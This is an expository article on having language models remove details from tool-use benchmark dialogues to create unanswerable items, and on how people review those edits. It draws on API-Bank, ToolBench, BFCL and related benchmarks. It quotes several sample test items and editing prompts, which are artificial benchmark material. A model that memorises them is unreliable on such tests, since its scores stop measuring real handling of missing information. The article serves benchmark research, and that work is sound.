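# Using a language model to make benchmark dialogues unanswerable, and the human review this needs

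## Why benchmark builders remove information from dialogues

Language model assistants now search, book, buy and send things on a user's behalf. Researchers test them with benchmarks, which are fixed collections of sample requests, partly to see whether they notice when the user has left something out. Suppose someone tells a trading assistant to buy shares but does not say which company's. A careful assistant would ask, instead of picking a company and placing an order that nobody could recall in real trading. *Asking Earns Nothing* (Liu and Han, 2026) takes this example from a well-known benchmark, and in its version a careless model picks the stock symbol that appears most often in the benchmark's answer keys.

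To test for this, benchmark builders need many requests with missing information. They can create them by taking dialogues in which the user has said everything necessary and deleting a detail from each. A strong language model can do this cheaply, but it makes mistakes, so people have to check its output.

An assistant of this kind works through APIs (application programming interfaces), which let one program use another in fixed ways. To use an API, the model writes a tool call, a structured request that names the API and gives values for its parameters. The call fails if a required parameter has no value, but an optional one can stay empty, often because the API has a default. In a simple example from *Learning to Ask* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2024), a user asks how the weather is today without naming a place, which the weather API needs. The place is essential information, and its absence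 makes the request unanswerable, meaning that the assistant cannot properly fulfil it from the dialogue, the tools and their defaults unless it asks the user or guesses. A benchmark instance combines one dialogue with the list of APIs the model may use, and its label records the right answer, which may be a particular tool call or simply whether any call can succeed.

### What complete requests leave untested

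Two of the best-known early tool-use benchmarks were designed to contain only requests that the assistant can fulfil. In *API-Bank*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023) programmed 73 everyday APIs and recruited computer science students as annotators, the people who write or label a benchmark's data. For the basic tasks, the annotators received a few randomly chosen APIs and had to think up a query that those APIs could resolve. In *ToolLLM*, Qin, Liang and colleagues (2023) instead had ChatGPT write the requests after reading the documentation of a few sampled APIs. Their dataset, ToolBench, is much larger, covering 16,464 APIs in 49 categories from the online marketplace RapidAPI.

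In both cases the tool comes first and the imaginary user second, so the user ends up knowing exactly what the tool needs. Some API-Bank dialogues do show the assistant asking for a password or a date, but the user then supplies it, and nothing is missing by the time the model has to act. A model that always makes a tool call is therefore not penalized for doing so. Wang and colleagues found that models tend to fill in a missing value arbitrarily, which they attribute to training on next-token prediction.

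Real users often leave out information. Wang and colleagues had ten volunteers write 1,000 requests for 100 ToolBench APIs, then sorted the faulty ones. Of the faulty requests, 56% lacked key information, such as the time for an alarm. According to *RealSWE* (2026), 88% of 718 real requests to coding agents gave only sparse information, compared with 7% of the problem statements in two standard coding benchmarks. A sparse coding request is not always unanswerable, since the agent can often find what it needs in the code. Still, the gap is large enough to make scores on polished requests alone suspect. Failures on underspecified requests can also be hard to notice. Among 616 valid queries to agents that operate apps and websites, *Morae* (2025) reports 107 underspecified commands that were wrongly marked "completed". In one underspecified query from that collection, a user requested the "best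 chocolate" on a website without saying what "best" meant.

The share-buying example comes from the multi-turn part of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL). Under its task definition, when information is missing, the assistant should ask a clarifying question or give another reply in plain language, without making a tool call. The judging instructions in *UniACE* (2026) are somewhat broader for the same kind of item. The assistant may ask for the missing value, infer it correctly from context, or explain what is missing and why it cannot continue. It may not invent a value or make the call without one.

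Between asking and guessing, an agent can state an assumption openly and then proceed. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), a study of agents that write research reports, treats this as a separate category. It seems reasonable for a report, because a reader who sees a wrong assumption can ask again. It is much less reasonable for a share order. When a tool call changes something in the world, asking or saying what is missing is the safer standard, and most of the benchmarks discussed here apply it.

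### Writing, collecting or editing

Builders can get unanswerable items by having people write them, by collecting them from real users, or by editing items that have an answer.

The classic example of writing unanswerable questions comes from reading comprehension, where a system answers questions about a paragraph. In the original SQuAD dataset, every question had its answer in the text, so a system could do well by picking whichever phrase looked most related to the question. *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) describes how crowdworkers were paid to write questions that the paragraph could not answer. Each question had to be relevant, and the paragraph had to contain a tempting wrong answer. One paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty without naming it, then names the Bald Eagle Protection Act, and the worker asked for the name of the treaty. The resulting dataset, SQuAD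 2.0, has 53,775 such questions. When Rajpurkar and colleagues inspected 100 of them, 7 turned out to be answerable, which gives a human error rate to compare with a machine's on the same job.

They also tested an earlier program that made questions unanswerable by rule, swapping names and numbers for similar ones and adjectives for their opposites. These edits were too easy to spot. The best system scored 89.6 out of 100 on a benchmark with them mixed in, but 67.6 on the one with human-written questions. Research in this area has since grown. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) assembled 20 datasets for testing whether models decline to answer when they should, and the 20 models it tested still had not solved the problem.

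Collecting from real users gives the most realistic requests, but it has limits. WikiQA, an early dataset built from Bing query logs, had only 3,047 questions, and nothing ensured that the accompanying text was relevant or contained a tempting wrong answer. In tool use, if a real user left out the date of a flight, the log may never show which date they had in mind, and then nobody can say what the correct tool call would have been. Using real logs also raises privacy problems. As a compromise, *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild* (2026) studied real logs for the ways users leave things unsaid, then had a language model write new tasks based on those patterns, so that no user's data would leak. The patterns include partial information, references to something mentioned earlier, and dependence on a much earlier turn. Only partial information would normally make a request unanswerable, because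 the other two patterns leave the detail somewhere in the conversation.

Wang and colleagues used 1,000 volunteer-written requests to learn which faults occur. To build their benchmark, they instead took 200 sound requests from ToolBench and edited them by hand to introduce faults.

Benchmark builders edit existing dialogues partly to save money. An API-Bank dialogue cost $8 on average, with two annotators discussing each one and two more checking it, and Li and colleagues still discarded 21.5% of the 400 they paid for. Someone who edits a finished dialogue doesn't have to pay for that work again. Having a model write dialogues from scratch is cheaper still, but at the time it was hard to get right. When Li and colleagues put all their requirements into one instruction, 5% of ChatGPT's output and 25% of GPT-4's was usable. They reached 94% only after splitting the job among five separately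 prompted models. Editing requires less of a model because most of the dialogue is already sound.

A builder who removes a detail from a dialogue also knows what is missing, and therefore which question the assistant should ask and what the user would reply. Wang and colleagues store both the question and the reply with every item. *ToolTurns* (2026), a benchmark of 2,620 initially underspecified problems, relies on the same kind of knowledge. Its simulated user has the withheld details and uses them to answer the assistant's questions.

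For scoring, the main advantage of removing information is that each edited item can be paired with its original. The original, called the source dialogue, contains everything needed to fulfil the request, while the corrupted dialogue has had a detail deliberately removed. Scored together, they form a matched pair. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score on corrupted dialogues alone, because refusing is the right answer to all of them, but it would get half the answers wrong on matched pairs. Liu and Han point out that any benchmark with an underspecified variant of an existing item already has such pairs, whether or not anyone scores them together.

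### Letting a machine edit and people check

Hand editing does not scale well, and rule-based editing gave items that were too easy. In *IDK-MRC*, Putri and Oh (2022) tried an approach between the two for Indonesian reading comprehension. They trained a fairly small language model on pairs of answerable and unanswerable questions from a translated SQuAD 2.0, then used it to rewrite answerable Indonesian questions as unanswerable ones. They kept a candidate if at least four of six question-answering models found no answer, or if at least four gave answers that all differed. From the remaining candidates, a program chose the one closest in wording to the original question.

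Four native speakers then scored every question on whether the paragraph lacked the answer, whether the question was relevant, and whether it was fluent. Of 6,196 machine-made questions, 3,190 were kept, 2,840 with perfect marks and 350 after a small correction. The annotators then wrote 2,000 more by hand, largely because about half of the model's questions in the test portion only replaced one name, date or term with another.

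Putri and Oh conclude that automatic generation saves time and money. One person took 32 hours to check about 2,000 machine-made questions, and at the measured pace would have needed 40 hours to write that many. But only about half of the machine-made questions were usable, so checking took nearly two minutes per usable question, compared with 1.2 minutes to write one from scratch. This comparison somewhat favours hand-writing, since the hand-written questions were also cross-checked, which presumably took time. Even so, the saving in human labour looks doubtful at this success rate. The saving depends heavily on how many of the machine's edits survive human review, in which people read the edited items and discard the bad ones.

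### Two ways to break a tool-use dialogue

Yang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Can Tool-augmented Large Language Models be Aware of Incomplete Conditions?*, applied this division of labour to tool use. They took 450 test instances from API-Bank and 764 from ToolBench and altered them in two ways. One replaces the tool that the request needs with a similar but useless one. In the other, GPT-4 removes part of what the user said. Two of the authors then read all the results and discarded the failures, leaving 1,610 items, 900 with a swapped tool and 710 with removed information. If GPT-4 made one attempt at each of the 1,214 instances, about 58% of its removals passed this review. That is not far above the 51% for Putri and Oh's much weaker model, though a dialogue with several APIs attached is arguably harder to edit than a single question.

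API-Bank's test set consists of 314 hand-written conversations, and those in the removal set average about five turns. A conversation with several tool calls presumably yields several instances, which would explain the total of 450. A ToolBench instance, by contrast, is a single message of around 50 words, often with more than one request and with about five APIs to choose from. The 764 ToolBench instances had also been filtered for solvability. In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (2024) asked three language models whether each of ToolBench's 1,100 test tasks was solvable, and only 765 passed, one more than Yang and colleagues count. So nearly a third of the tasks in a benchmark of supposedly complete requests were doubtful before any information was removed. Deleting a detail from one of those tasks would test nothing, because the original might be unsolvable too.

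For the tool swap, a program joins each API's name and description and converts the text into a vector, a list of numbers that lies close to the vectors of texts with similar meanings. It then replaces the needed API with one of its nearest neighbours from a separate pool. In one case, a user asks for a stock price, and the program replaces the API that looks up stock prices with one that looks up the user's account balance. The swap can leave a request answerable, as when a user wanted synonyms for "plethora" and the program replaced the dictionary with a search engine, which could well find them. But the swap doesn't change the user's words, so the dialogue still reads as it did before. The right response also differs from the one for a missing detail. Asking a clarifying question can't supply a missing tool, so the assistant can only say that it cannot help.

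Removing information is more delicate because it changes what the user said. GPT-4 receives the dialogue, the API descriptions, and five worked examples (few-shot examples), and it writes out its reasoning before giving the edited version. In one successful edit, the user asks how many pages of a company's website Google has indexed and then gives the address. GPT-4 deletes only the sentence with the address, which is the one parameter the API requires, and leaves a question that a person might easily type.

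Some edits fail because the request can still be completed without the deleted detail. The benchmark then contains a solvable case whose label marks a correct tool call as a mistake. Other edits remove a necessary detail but leave the dialogue unnatural, meaning ungrammatical, incoherent or implausible as something a user would say. A model might then detect the clumsy edit rather than the missing information.

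## What makes a dialogue unanswerable

An edit makes a dialogue unanswerable if it removes something the request needs and the assistant can't get it any other way. Checking this can take several steps. In a dialogue that Yang and colleagues took from API-Bank, a user wants to check an alarm for 6:30 on a March morning. The assistant asks for an email address, a username and a password, and the user gives all three. To make the dialogue unanswerable, GPT-4 deleted the password.

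The assistant has two APIs. One looks up alarms and needs a time and a token, which is a code that identifies the user. The user never states a token, but the other API issues one when given a username and password. GPT-4 deleted the password, so the assistant can't get a token or look up the alarm, and the request is now unanswerable. Deleting the email address instead would have left the request answerable, because neither API uses it. The assistant in the dialogue asked for the email address anyway, so a detail can be inessential even when the assistant asks for it.

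### Required details and where they come from

A reviewer can settle such cases by listing everything the request requires, then checking each item against the places it could come from:

- the words of the dialogue, including earlier turns
- what those words entail, given arithmetic and common knowledge
- the default values of the tools
- a lookup that the assistant may make
- the current state of the environment, such as an account the user has already logged in to

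The request is unanswerable exactly when at least one required item can't be obtained from the permitted sources, either directly or through a chain like the one from password to token. Permitting another source can only add to the items available, so it may make an unanswerable request answerable but never the reverse.

An item is "required" if the edited request needs it, regardless of what the user wanted in the original dialogue, because the assistant sees only the edited request. A source "supplies" an item only if it determines the item's value, so a lookup that returns ten candidates does not supply it.

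### Which sources count

Benchmarks differ in where they let a model find missing information, so the same edit can make a dialogue unanswerable in one benchmark but not in another. Suppose an edit deletes the name of a file. *LHAW* (Pu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) removes details from long agent tasks, some of them set in a simulated company. An agent may recover a missing detail by exploring, for instance by listing the contents of a folder. If agents reliably infer the missing detail in trial runs, *LHAW* classes the edit as benign. In Yang and colleagues' main test, the model sees only the dialogue and the API descriptions and answers yes or no, so it cannot search a folder for the name. When Liu and Han checked pairs from BFCL, they did not count a value as given if the assistant could only discover it in the environment or guess it.

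Deleting the file name could therefore leave a dialogue answerable in one benchmark and make it a good unanswerable test item in another, depending on what the assistant may consult. The label "unanswerable" means little until the benchmark's builder has specified this.

The strict rule makes most sense when the missing item is a choice. When Liu and Han tested Qwen3.8-Max on the share-buying request, it checked the login, the account balance and the user's watchlist, then replied that the stock symbol was missing and that it would not guess on an irreversible trade. None of those lookups could have helped, because a watchlist records which shares someone follows, not which one they want to buy today. A missing fact, however, can sometimes be looked up. If a folder holds a single report, opening the folder settles which report the user meant, and an assistant that asks anyway wastes the user's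 time. A rule that ignores everything discoverable will label some such requests unanswerable when a resourceful assistant could rightly complete them.

### Ambiguity, contradiction, missing tools and permission

Several other problems that are easy to confuse with missing information also give an assistant reason to stop. Pu and colleagues distinguish underspecification, where the request lacks something critical, from semantic ambiguity, where it has several valid interpretations that each lead to a potentially complete answer. Under the definition above, the sources contain no value for a required item when information is missing, and several when the request is ambiguous. A contradiction also involves more than one value, but they conflict, as when a user asks for a table on Tuesday the 5th and the 5th is a Wednesday.

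Asking the user is often right in all of these cases. But the label "unanswerable" is less certain for an ambiguous request, since an assistant that picks the most sensible reading has not invented anything. Missing information and ambiguity are also hard to tell apart in practice. *LHAW* gives an instruction to send a report to "the team", without saying which team, as an example of underspecification, and its accompanying list of warning signs includes unclear references. Deleting a name often leaves a phrase like this, which one reader will call missing information and another will call ambiguous. For a benchmark, this distinction matters less than whether the permitted sources leave exactly one possible value.

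When a tool is missing, a dialogue may be unanswerable even though the user has given all the necessary information. In one dialogue with a swapped tool, a user wants to record a blood pressure reading, but the only API retrieves readings already on file for a given period. ChatGPT correctly judged that it could not make the call, but it wrongly blamed the user for not giving a start and end time. Supplying those times would not have let the user record the reading.

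An assistant can sometimes still do a task after losing the tool for it, as with the search engine that could stand in for a dictionary. This also happens in BFCL, where one of the categories with missing information withholds a function instead of a value. An assistant without the function for moving files can copy the file, check the copy and delete the original. Liu and Han replayed seven models' attempts at such items, keeping those in which the model had reached the expected state beforehand. Depending on the model, between 14% and 24% of these attempts reached the intended result by another route. One item withholds a function that converts litres to gallons, but a language model can do that arithmetic without a tool. A reviewer therefore has to consider what an assistant could do by combining the remaining tools with ordinary knowledge.

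A request is still answerable when the assistant lacks only the user's permission to act. An assistant may have every detail it needs to delete a file or spend money and still ask the user to confirm, but the confirmation adds no new details. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026) found in *CAREFUL-BENCH* that no turn in BFCL's multi-turn part rewards asking for permission, although 322 of the 734 turns in its basic category call for a destructive action, such as deleting files, sending messages or cancelling orders.

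### Missing details that the request does not need

The hardest cases for a reviewer are those where an edit has clearly removed a detail but the assistant can still fulfill the request. In one ToolBench dialogue, a user needs unique identifiers (GUIDs) for the documents in a project and says 50 will be enough. GPT-4 removed the sentence with the number. Yang and colleagues list this among the failed edits. The number is optional in the API that generates identifiers in bulk and defaults to 20, so the assistant can still make a valid call.

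Rejecting the edit seems right because the default of 20 is a reasonable answer to the request as worded. Twenty may be too few if the user wants an identifier for each document, but nothing in the edited dialogue suggests a larger number, and a user who runs short can ask for more.

That reasoning does not extend to every default. Another ToolBench API, which the tool-swapping program picked as a substitute, generates QR codes. Its one required parameter is the data to encode, and its documentation gives a default of "1234". An assistant could make that call without asking the user anything, but the QR code would be useless. A default should count as a source only if a user who made the request would plausibly accept the result. A program that checks whether each parameter has a value would wrongly accept "1234".

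An edit also fails if it leaves a different but complete request. Pu and colleagues give the example of "Find me all users between the age of 18-34". Without the age range, it becomes "Find me all users", which an assistant can carry out. The assistant should not be marked down for returning everyone, since nobody reading the edited sentence would suspect that an age range had been removed. In one of their source benchmarks, 18 of 233 edited tasks were new tasks of this kind. Deleting one whole request from a message that contains two has the same effect, and Yang and colleagues discarded such items if the APIs could still handle what remained.

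In one BFCL item, by contrast, the user wants to convert "some gallons" into litres. The conversion needs a quantity, and neither the dialogue nor a default provides one. The word "some" also shows that the quantity is missing. An age range only narrows a request, so removing it leaves a broader request that still makes sense. Deleting details that narrow a request is therefore risky, because the dialogue may still be answerable.

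A fact can also be absent and sound important, yet make no difference to what the assistant should do. Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *From Questions to Decisions*, built such facts into Ask2Decide, a benchmark of 43 planning tasks. The agent receives a request and incomplete records, while an operator, played by a person or a language model, has facts about the day that the records lack. In one task, the agent plans rides for two vehicles. Vehicle 1 must return by 10:00, not 11:40 as recorded, which changes the best plan. Vehicle 2 must return by 10:40, but the best plan is the same with or without that deadline. Tang and colleagues call such a harmless look-alike a twin.

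They measure what it costs not to know a fact. A plan that cannot be carried out has a loss of 1. For any other plan, the loss is its gap to the best plan as a share of the best plan's value, up to a maximum of 1. An agent that doesn't know whether a fact h holds must pick one plan for both possibilities, so its regret is the worst-case loss of the safest plan:

regret(h) = min over all plans x of max(loss of x if h holds, loss of x if h does not hold)

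The regret is zero when the same plan is best either way, and then no question about h can improve the decision. A fact can therefore affect the outcome and still have zero regret. In a task about blending sweets, the highest possible profit is $2,800, but it would be $3,250 if glucose syrup were still at its recorded price. The price rise doesn't change the best blend, so the regret is zero once the agent knows the other facts. The true price of maltose does change the best blend, and its regret is 0.093.

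The same test works for a detail deleted from a dialogue. If every plausible value would lead to the same tool calls, the detail was not essential. The email address in the alarm dialogue was not essential, since the assistant would make the same two calls whatever the address was. Telling essential details from inessential ones is hard for models too. Three of the four models that Tang and colleagues evaluated asked questions regularly, and their questions uncovered 39–52% of the facts that change the best plan, but also 32–41% of the twins.

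Regret depends on what else the agent knows. The early return of vehicle 1 has a regret of 0.353 for an agent that has only the records, but 0.007 for one that also knows all the other hidden facts. The regret of a 25-minute limit on each ride rises instead, from zero for the first agent to 0.141 for the second. So a builder who deletes two details from the same dialogue can't judge each as if the other were still there.

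Ask2Decide also shows that the definition works only if the permitted sources are correct. The records contain a return time for vehicle 1, but it is wrong. Every required item has a value, so the request looks answerable, yet the resulting plan may be impossible to carry out. To handle an outdated record, an agent has to doubt an entry that looks fine. Corrupted dialogues test a different skill, noticing that a request lacks a quantity.

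### Errors in a widely used benchmark

BFCL shows how often such problems get into a widely used benchmark. Its multi-turn categories share 200 conversations, and the two categories with missing information each add one turn to every conversation. On that turn the assistant lacks either a value or a function, which the next turn supplies. *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)* (Patil, Mao et al., 2025) describes the benchmark as a combination of expert-curated and user-contributed functions and prompts, so its errors do not measure how often a language model would make them.

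Liu and Han went through 231 pairs by hand, each consisting of a complete turn and its incomplete version. In all of them, the complete turn calls for an action that changes something, such as placing an order or writing a file. They left out another 134 pairs, nearly all of which call only for a lookup, because there would be no action to hold back from. Their rulings divide as follows:

| Ruling | Value removed | Function removed | Total |
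|---|---|---|---|
| Valid | 103 | 93 | 196 |
| Construction error | 7 | 1 | 8 |
| Compound request | 4 | 23 | 27 |
| All pairs | 114 | 117 | 231 |

In a construction error, the incomplete turn does not justify a clarifying question, so the assistant is right to act on it. The most common cause is that the missing value appears elsewhere in the dialogue. In three pairs, the user gave the value in an earlier turn; in one of these, it was an access code. In a fourth, the user leaves out a place of origin but dictates a tweet that contains it. One of GPT-4's edits had a similar error, and Yang and colleagues rejected it. In that dialogue, a user asks for news about sustainable development goals and the assistant asks for a keyword. The edit replaces the user's answer with a vague request for help, but the topic is still in the first message.

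Two more errors concern a user ID. The user has already logged in and the call does not use the ID, so the assistant can proceed without it. These errors are easy to miss when reading only the conversation, because the evidence is in the account state. In another pair, the incomplete turn is identical to the complete one, so nothing is missing. The remaining error is the only one that involves a withheld function. The reference answer for its complete turn is faulty because it leaves out a directory that the user asked for.

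The pairs with a removed value are the most similar to corrupted dialogues, and about 6% of them are construction errors. This is close to the rate in SQuAD 2.0, where 7% of the supposedly unanswerable questions turned out to have an answer. The rate in BFCL as released is probably somewhat higher, because Liu and Han excluded 31 faulty items from the multi-turn part before this check, two of them because the edit changed nothing in the underlying scenario.

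### Requests that the assistant can partly fulfil

The 27 compound requests are not errors in the same sense, because the user has also asked for a step that doesn't depend on what is missing. In one of them, the user wants the car doors locked, the parking brake on, the brake pedal pressed and the engine started, but BFCL has withheld the function that locks the doors. The assistant can still engage the parking brake and press the pedal. It can't start the engine, even though it has the function for that, because the simulator requires all the doors to be locked first.

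BFCL's task definition rules out any tool call on such a turn. There is a good case against applying this rule to the parking brake. The user explicitly asked for the brake, engaging it is harmless and easy to undo, and nothing the user could say about the doors would change that request. Waiting to engage it until the problem with the locks is resolved would be unhelpful and have no benefit.

On the other hand, the parts of a request usually serve one purpose, and the user may not want some of them without the rest. In another compound request, the user asks for a flight booking and a tweet, but the booking function is withheld. The assistant could still post the tweet, but if it announces the trip, the user's followers would read about a flight the user does not have. In a third case, the missing function retrieves an invoice. The assistant could still book the flight, but a traveller who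 needs the invoice to reclaim the cost might prefer to wait. Doing part of the work can also lead the user to think all of it is done.

On balance, the assistant should do part of a request if that part is easy to reverse and no answer from the user could change it, then say plainly what remains. By that standard, a label that forbids every tool call is too strict for the parking brake and about right for the tweet. Liu and Han report results under both readings. Under the lenient one, they do not penalize a model for steps that don't depend on what was missing. They had to list those steps for each of the 27 requests, accounting for indirect dependencies like the one between the doors and the engine.

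Only 4 of the 114 BFCL pairs with a removed value had such requests. They are likely to be a bigger problem in ToolBench, where a single message often contains several requests. The yes-or-no format makes the problem worse. Yang and colleagues ask a model whether it can address the user's request by making an API call, and neither answer is quite right when half of the request is feasible. The simplest remedy is to block every part of the request. In one of their ToolBench items, the user wants to validate a company's VAT number and see the VAT rates for Germany. The edited version leaves out both the number and the country, so neither part can be done and the answer is "no".

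## Instructing the model: the prompt, the written reasoning and the examples

When GPT-4 edited the VAT message, it had no instruction to block every part of a compound request. The prompt that Yang and colleagues gave it is short and covers only the general case. Only the API descriptions and the conversation change from one dialogue to the next.

### The prompt step by step

The prompt first gives GPT-4 the role of an expert in data annotation who processes user requests, API descriptions and API calls. Such roles are customary, but this one doesn't guard against any particular failure and probably adds little. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares 64 versions of a prompt for classifying texts. Agreement with human labels was about 1.3 percentage points higher when the prompt included a role, and about 3.1 points higher when it included explicit rules.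 Editing is a different task, but explicit rules probably matter more than a role there too.

The prompt then tells GPT-4 to remove information from the user's request so that the request still sounds natural but the API call fails. GPT-4 could make the call fail by deleting nearly everything the user said, which is why the request must still sound natural. Requiring the call to fail rules out deletions that make no difference to it, such as removing a polite phrase that no API uses.

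However, a call can succeed even when the request is unanswerable, as the QR code call does with its useless default of "1234". A call may also fail when the request is answerable, because it lacks an identifier that another API could have looked up. A model that follows the prompt's wording literally will get both cases wrong.

GPT-4 then has to compare the request with the API descriptions and the API call, and work out which parameters the API needs. This should prevent cases where the dialogue stays solvable because GPT-4 deleted something that sounds important but that no API uses, like the email address in the alarm dialogue. The instructions mention the API call several times, but the template has no slot for it. An API-Bank conversation may record calls that the assistant has already made, such as the first dictionary lookup of "plethora", but not the call it should make next. So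 GPT-4 has to work out which API the request needs and which values go into it, which isn't trivial with five ToolBench APIs to choose from.

GPT-4 must write out its reasoning before changing anything. The order matters because a language model generates each word based on the ones before it, so reasoning written after the edit could justify it but not shape it. More recent prompts keep this order. In *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026), a model that writes small changes to test problems must first fill in a "reasoning" field, where it considers whether the change is too obvious.

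GPT-4 also chooses which detail to remove at this stage. The detail must bear on the APIs, and removing it must leave the dialogue's context intact, so GPT-4 must not delete the request itself or a remark that later turns refer to. Yang and colleagues still had to discard dialogues in which the last turn no longer belonged to the user, presumably because GPT-4 had deleted the user's whole reply.

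GPT-4 makes the edit last, and must leave the rest of the dialogue unchanged. This keeps the two dialogues in a matched pair as similar as possible, so if a model responds to them differently, the missing detail is the likely reason. But the rule causes problems when another speaker repeats the detail. In one edited dialogue, a user asks about diseases linked to a symptom without naming it. The assistant offers to search for diseases related to fatigue, then asks for the symptom, and the user declines to say. GPT-4 presumably removed "fatigue" from the user's turns but not the assistant's. The result makes little sense, and the missing detail is arguably still there. Yang and colleagues nevertheless print this dialogue as an example of a model correctly explaining what was missing, so it seems to have passed human review.

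The output has two fields, "thought" for the reasoning and "answer" for the edited conversation, so a program can extract the conversation without the reasoning. If the two were mixed, some of the reasoning might end up in the benchmark and give the tested model a hint about what to look for.

The prompt has no rule about optional parameters or defaults, and GPT-4 has no way to decline. The failed edit of the GUID request shows why both matter. One of the two APIs in that dialogue takes no parameters, and the other takes only an optional one. Deleting a value could not make the request unanswerable, but GPT-4 had to return an edit, so it deleted the number.

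Assuming GPT-4 made one attempt per instance, 304 of the 450 API-Bank edits (68%) passed review, compared with 406 of the 764 ToolBench edits (53%). The gaps in the prompt may explain part of this difference, since a ToolBench message often contains several requests. The two sources also differ in other ways, such as ToolBench's much longer API descriptions.

### The alarm dialogue

The easiest way to find the essential information in the alarm dialogue is to start from the API that does what the user wants and work backwards. Working back from the alarm through the login token shows that the time, the username and the password are essential.

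GPT-4 could have removed any of the three, but they aren't equally good choices. Without the time, the user would be asking to check "my alarm", a broader request that still makes sense, and an assistant might try to show whatever alarm is set. Removing the username, JaneSmith, would leave a strong clue in the email address, janesmith@example.com. GPT-4 removed the password, which nothing else in the dialogue reveals, though it may not have reasoned this way.

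After the edit, the user's reply contains only the email address and the username. This looks like an ordinary slip, because the assistant had asked for three things at once and people often overlook one. The edit also needed no new words, since a detail is easier to remove cleanly when it is one item in a longer reply. In the dialogue about sustainable development goals, deleting the keyword would have left an empty turn, so GPT-4 had to invent a reply, which doesn't answer the assistant's question.

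The user's password in the alarm dialogue is the word "password", a small flaw that neither the prompt nor the edit could have fixed. A model that fills in the missing password with an obvious placeholder could get a valid token by luck. The request still counts as unanswerable, because the model would be guessing, but a test that only checked whether the call succeeded would not detect the guess.

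### What the five examples can add

Yang and colleagues wrote their few-shot examples by hand and formatted them as earlier exchanges between a person and an assistant, so the prompt reads as if the model has already done the task several times.

Examples can show things that are hard to put into rules. "Natural-sounding", for instance, is a vague standard that may leave unclear how much rewording is allowed. An example shows whether to delete a word, a clause or a sentence, how to repair the remaining text, and how detailed the reasoning should be. One good example could also show that a missing password blocks a later API call because the call needs a token obtained with that password, which would take several sentences to explain in general terms.

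A more recent prompt, from *StateAlign* (Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues, 2026), has a model remove details from user messages to make training data for tool-using assistants. One of its rules is to remove anything that would let the assistant work out the missing value, such as an alias or a code. In the accompanying example, a user asks for the financial filings of "Apple (AAPL)", and the value to remove is the stock symbol AAPL. The edited version asks for the filings of "the company I'm researching". Deleting only the symbol would not have been enough, because any assistant knows Apple's. The example shows both why the name has to be removed too and how to reword the sentence without it.

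The drawback is that a model may copy features of the examples that nobody meant as instructions. If all five examples show the last item in a list being deleted, many of the model's edits may do the same. Choosing varied source dialogues only partly solves this. In *Generative Data Refinement* (2025), a dataset made by rewriting real texts was far more varied than one made of synthetic conversations, and slightly more varied than the originals. Edited dialogues should likewise keep the variety of topics in their sources, but the edits can still be repetitive. Putri and Oh's model, for example, made many simple swaps of names and dates. According to *Multi-Sample Prompting and Actor-Critic Prompt Optimization for Diverse Synthetic Data Generation* (2025), few-shot examples give builders more control over synthetic data, but the data tends to remain repetitive.

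Yang and colleagues don't print their five examples, so it is hard to tell whether this happened in their work. At least two of the API-Bank dialogues in their paper, the alarm request and one about a bank balance, lack a password that the assistant had just asked for. The examples may have led to this, but many API-Bank dialogues involve a login, and the password is often a sensible thing to remove. Either way, a benchmark with many such items largely tests whether a model detects a missing password.

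Choosing examples more systematically might help. *FitCF* (2025) describes a method for making edits meant to change how a classifier labels a text. The method groups the source texts into clusters and takes two examples from each, ten in total for one dataset and eight for another, so that they cover the range of the data. A separate classifier checks that each example changes the label. For tool use, the equivalent would be to take examples from different kinds of request and confirm that each edited version is unanswerable.

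Yang and colleagues write that the reasoning and the examples improved the quality of the edits. But they don't report testing the prompt with either one removed, so how much each contributed is unknown.

### The same prompt with two models

The choice of model matters. For *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) wanted unanswerable mathematics problems to train models to admit when they don't know. They gave OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o the same instructions for editing a collection of 40,307 problems, many from competitions.

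The prompt describes five kinds of edit, with one example of each. The model can remove key information, make it ambiguous, add an impossible condition, ask about someone who isn't in the problem, or delete the question. One example removes the length of a charity race, so nobody can work out how much the runner's parents will donate. The model chooses whichever kind suits the problem and isn't limited to these five.

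The prompt also contains safeguards that Yang and colleagues' prompt lacks. After each edit, the model should try to solve the new problem, and edit the problem again if it succeeds. The model must avoid words like "unknown" and "missing", which would give the edit away. If a problem can't reasonably be made unanswerable, the model may reply "I can't", which would have suited the GUID request.

Two authors, who agreed only moderately often, checked 300 random samples. They judged 86.93% of o3-mini's edits correct and 66.78% of GPT-4o's. Most of GPT-4o's failed edits left the problem solvable or broke it in a trivial way. The dataset's test portion has 246 verified problems, which is 86.93% of 283. If those problems come from the same sample, o3-mini probably left about 17 of the 300 unedited, and its score covers only the problems it edited.

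o3-mini may have done better than GPT-4o because it is better at mathematics, since recognizing that a competition problem has become unsolvable is a mathematical skill. OpenAI also trained o3-mini, unlike GPT-4o, to reason at length before answering. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the prompt told both models to think step by step and their training differed in other ways. A model that edits tool-use dialogues needs to understand APIs instead, so two models could rank differently on that task. All of these models, including GPT-4, are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a current model would achieve.

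The examples in the prompt may have contributed to GPT-4o's failures. Shi and colleagues wanted to avoid edits that are easy to spot, such as changing a time to "25:15 o'clock". Yet one of their examples has a machine produce cans "every 0 minutes", and another cuts the final question to the single word "How?". A model that imitates these examples will produce the kind of broken problem that Shi and colleagues wanted to avoid.

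### Giving the model less to decide

Some prompts from 2026 no longer ask the editing model to find the essential information. *Simulating Complex Multi-Turn Tool Calling Interactions in Stateless Execution Environments* (Crouse, Abdelaziz and colleagues, 2026) generates conversations for training small models to use tools. Its missing-parameter prompt gives the editing model, GPT-OSS-120B, the complete request, the tool calls that fulfil it, and a list of the values to leave out. The model writes a nearly identical request without those values, followed by the assistant's clarifying question and the user's answer. For example, a user asks for the monthly payment on a $35,000 car at 5.2% interest. The assistant asks for the down payment and the length of the loan, and the user replies with $8,000 and 60 months.

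This prompt includes the tool call, which Yang and colleagues' template left out. The model doesn't have to infer which values matter, so it is less likely to delete something irrelevant. But the prompt doesn't instruct it to check whether the listed values are required or have defaults, so errors in the list will lead to bad edits. Pu and colleagues also separate finding a detail from removing it.

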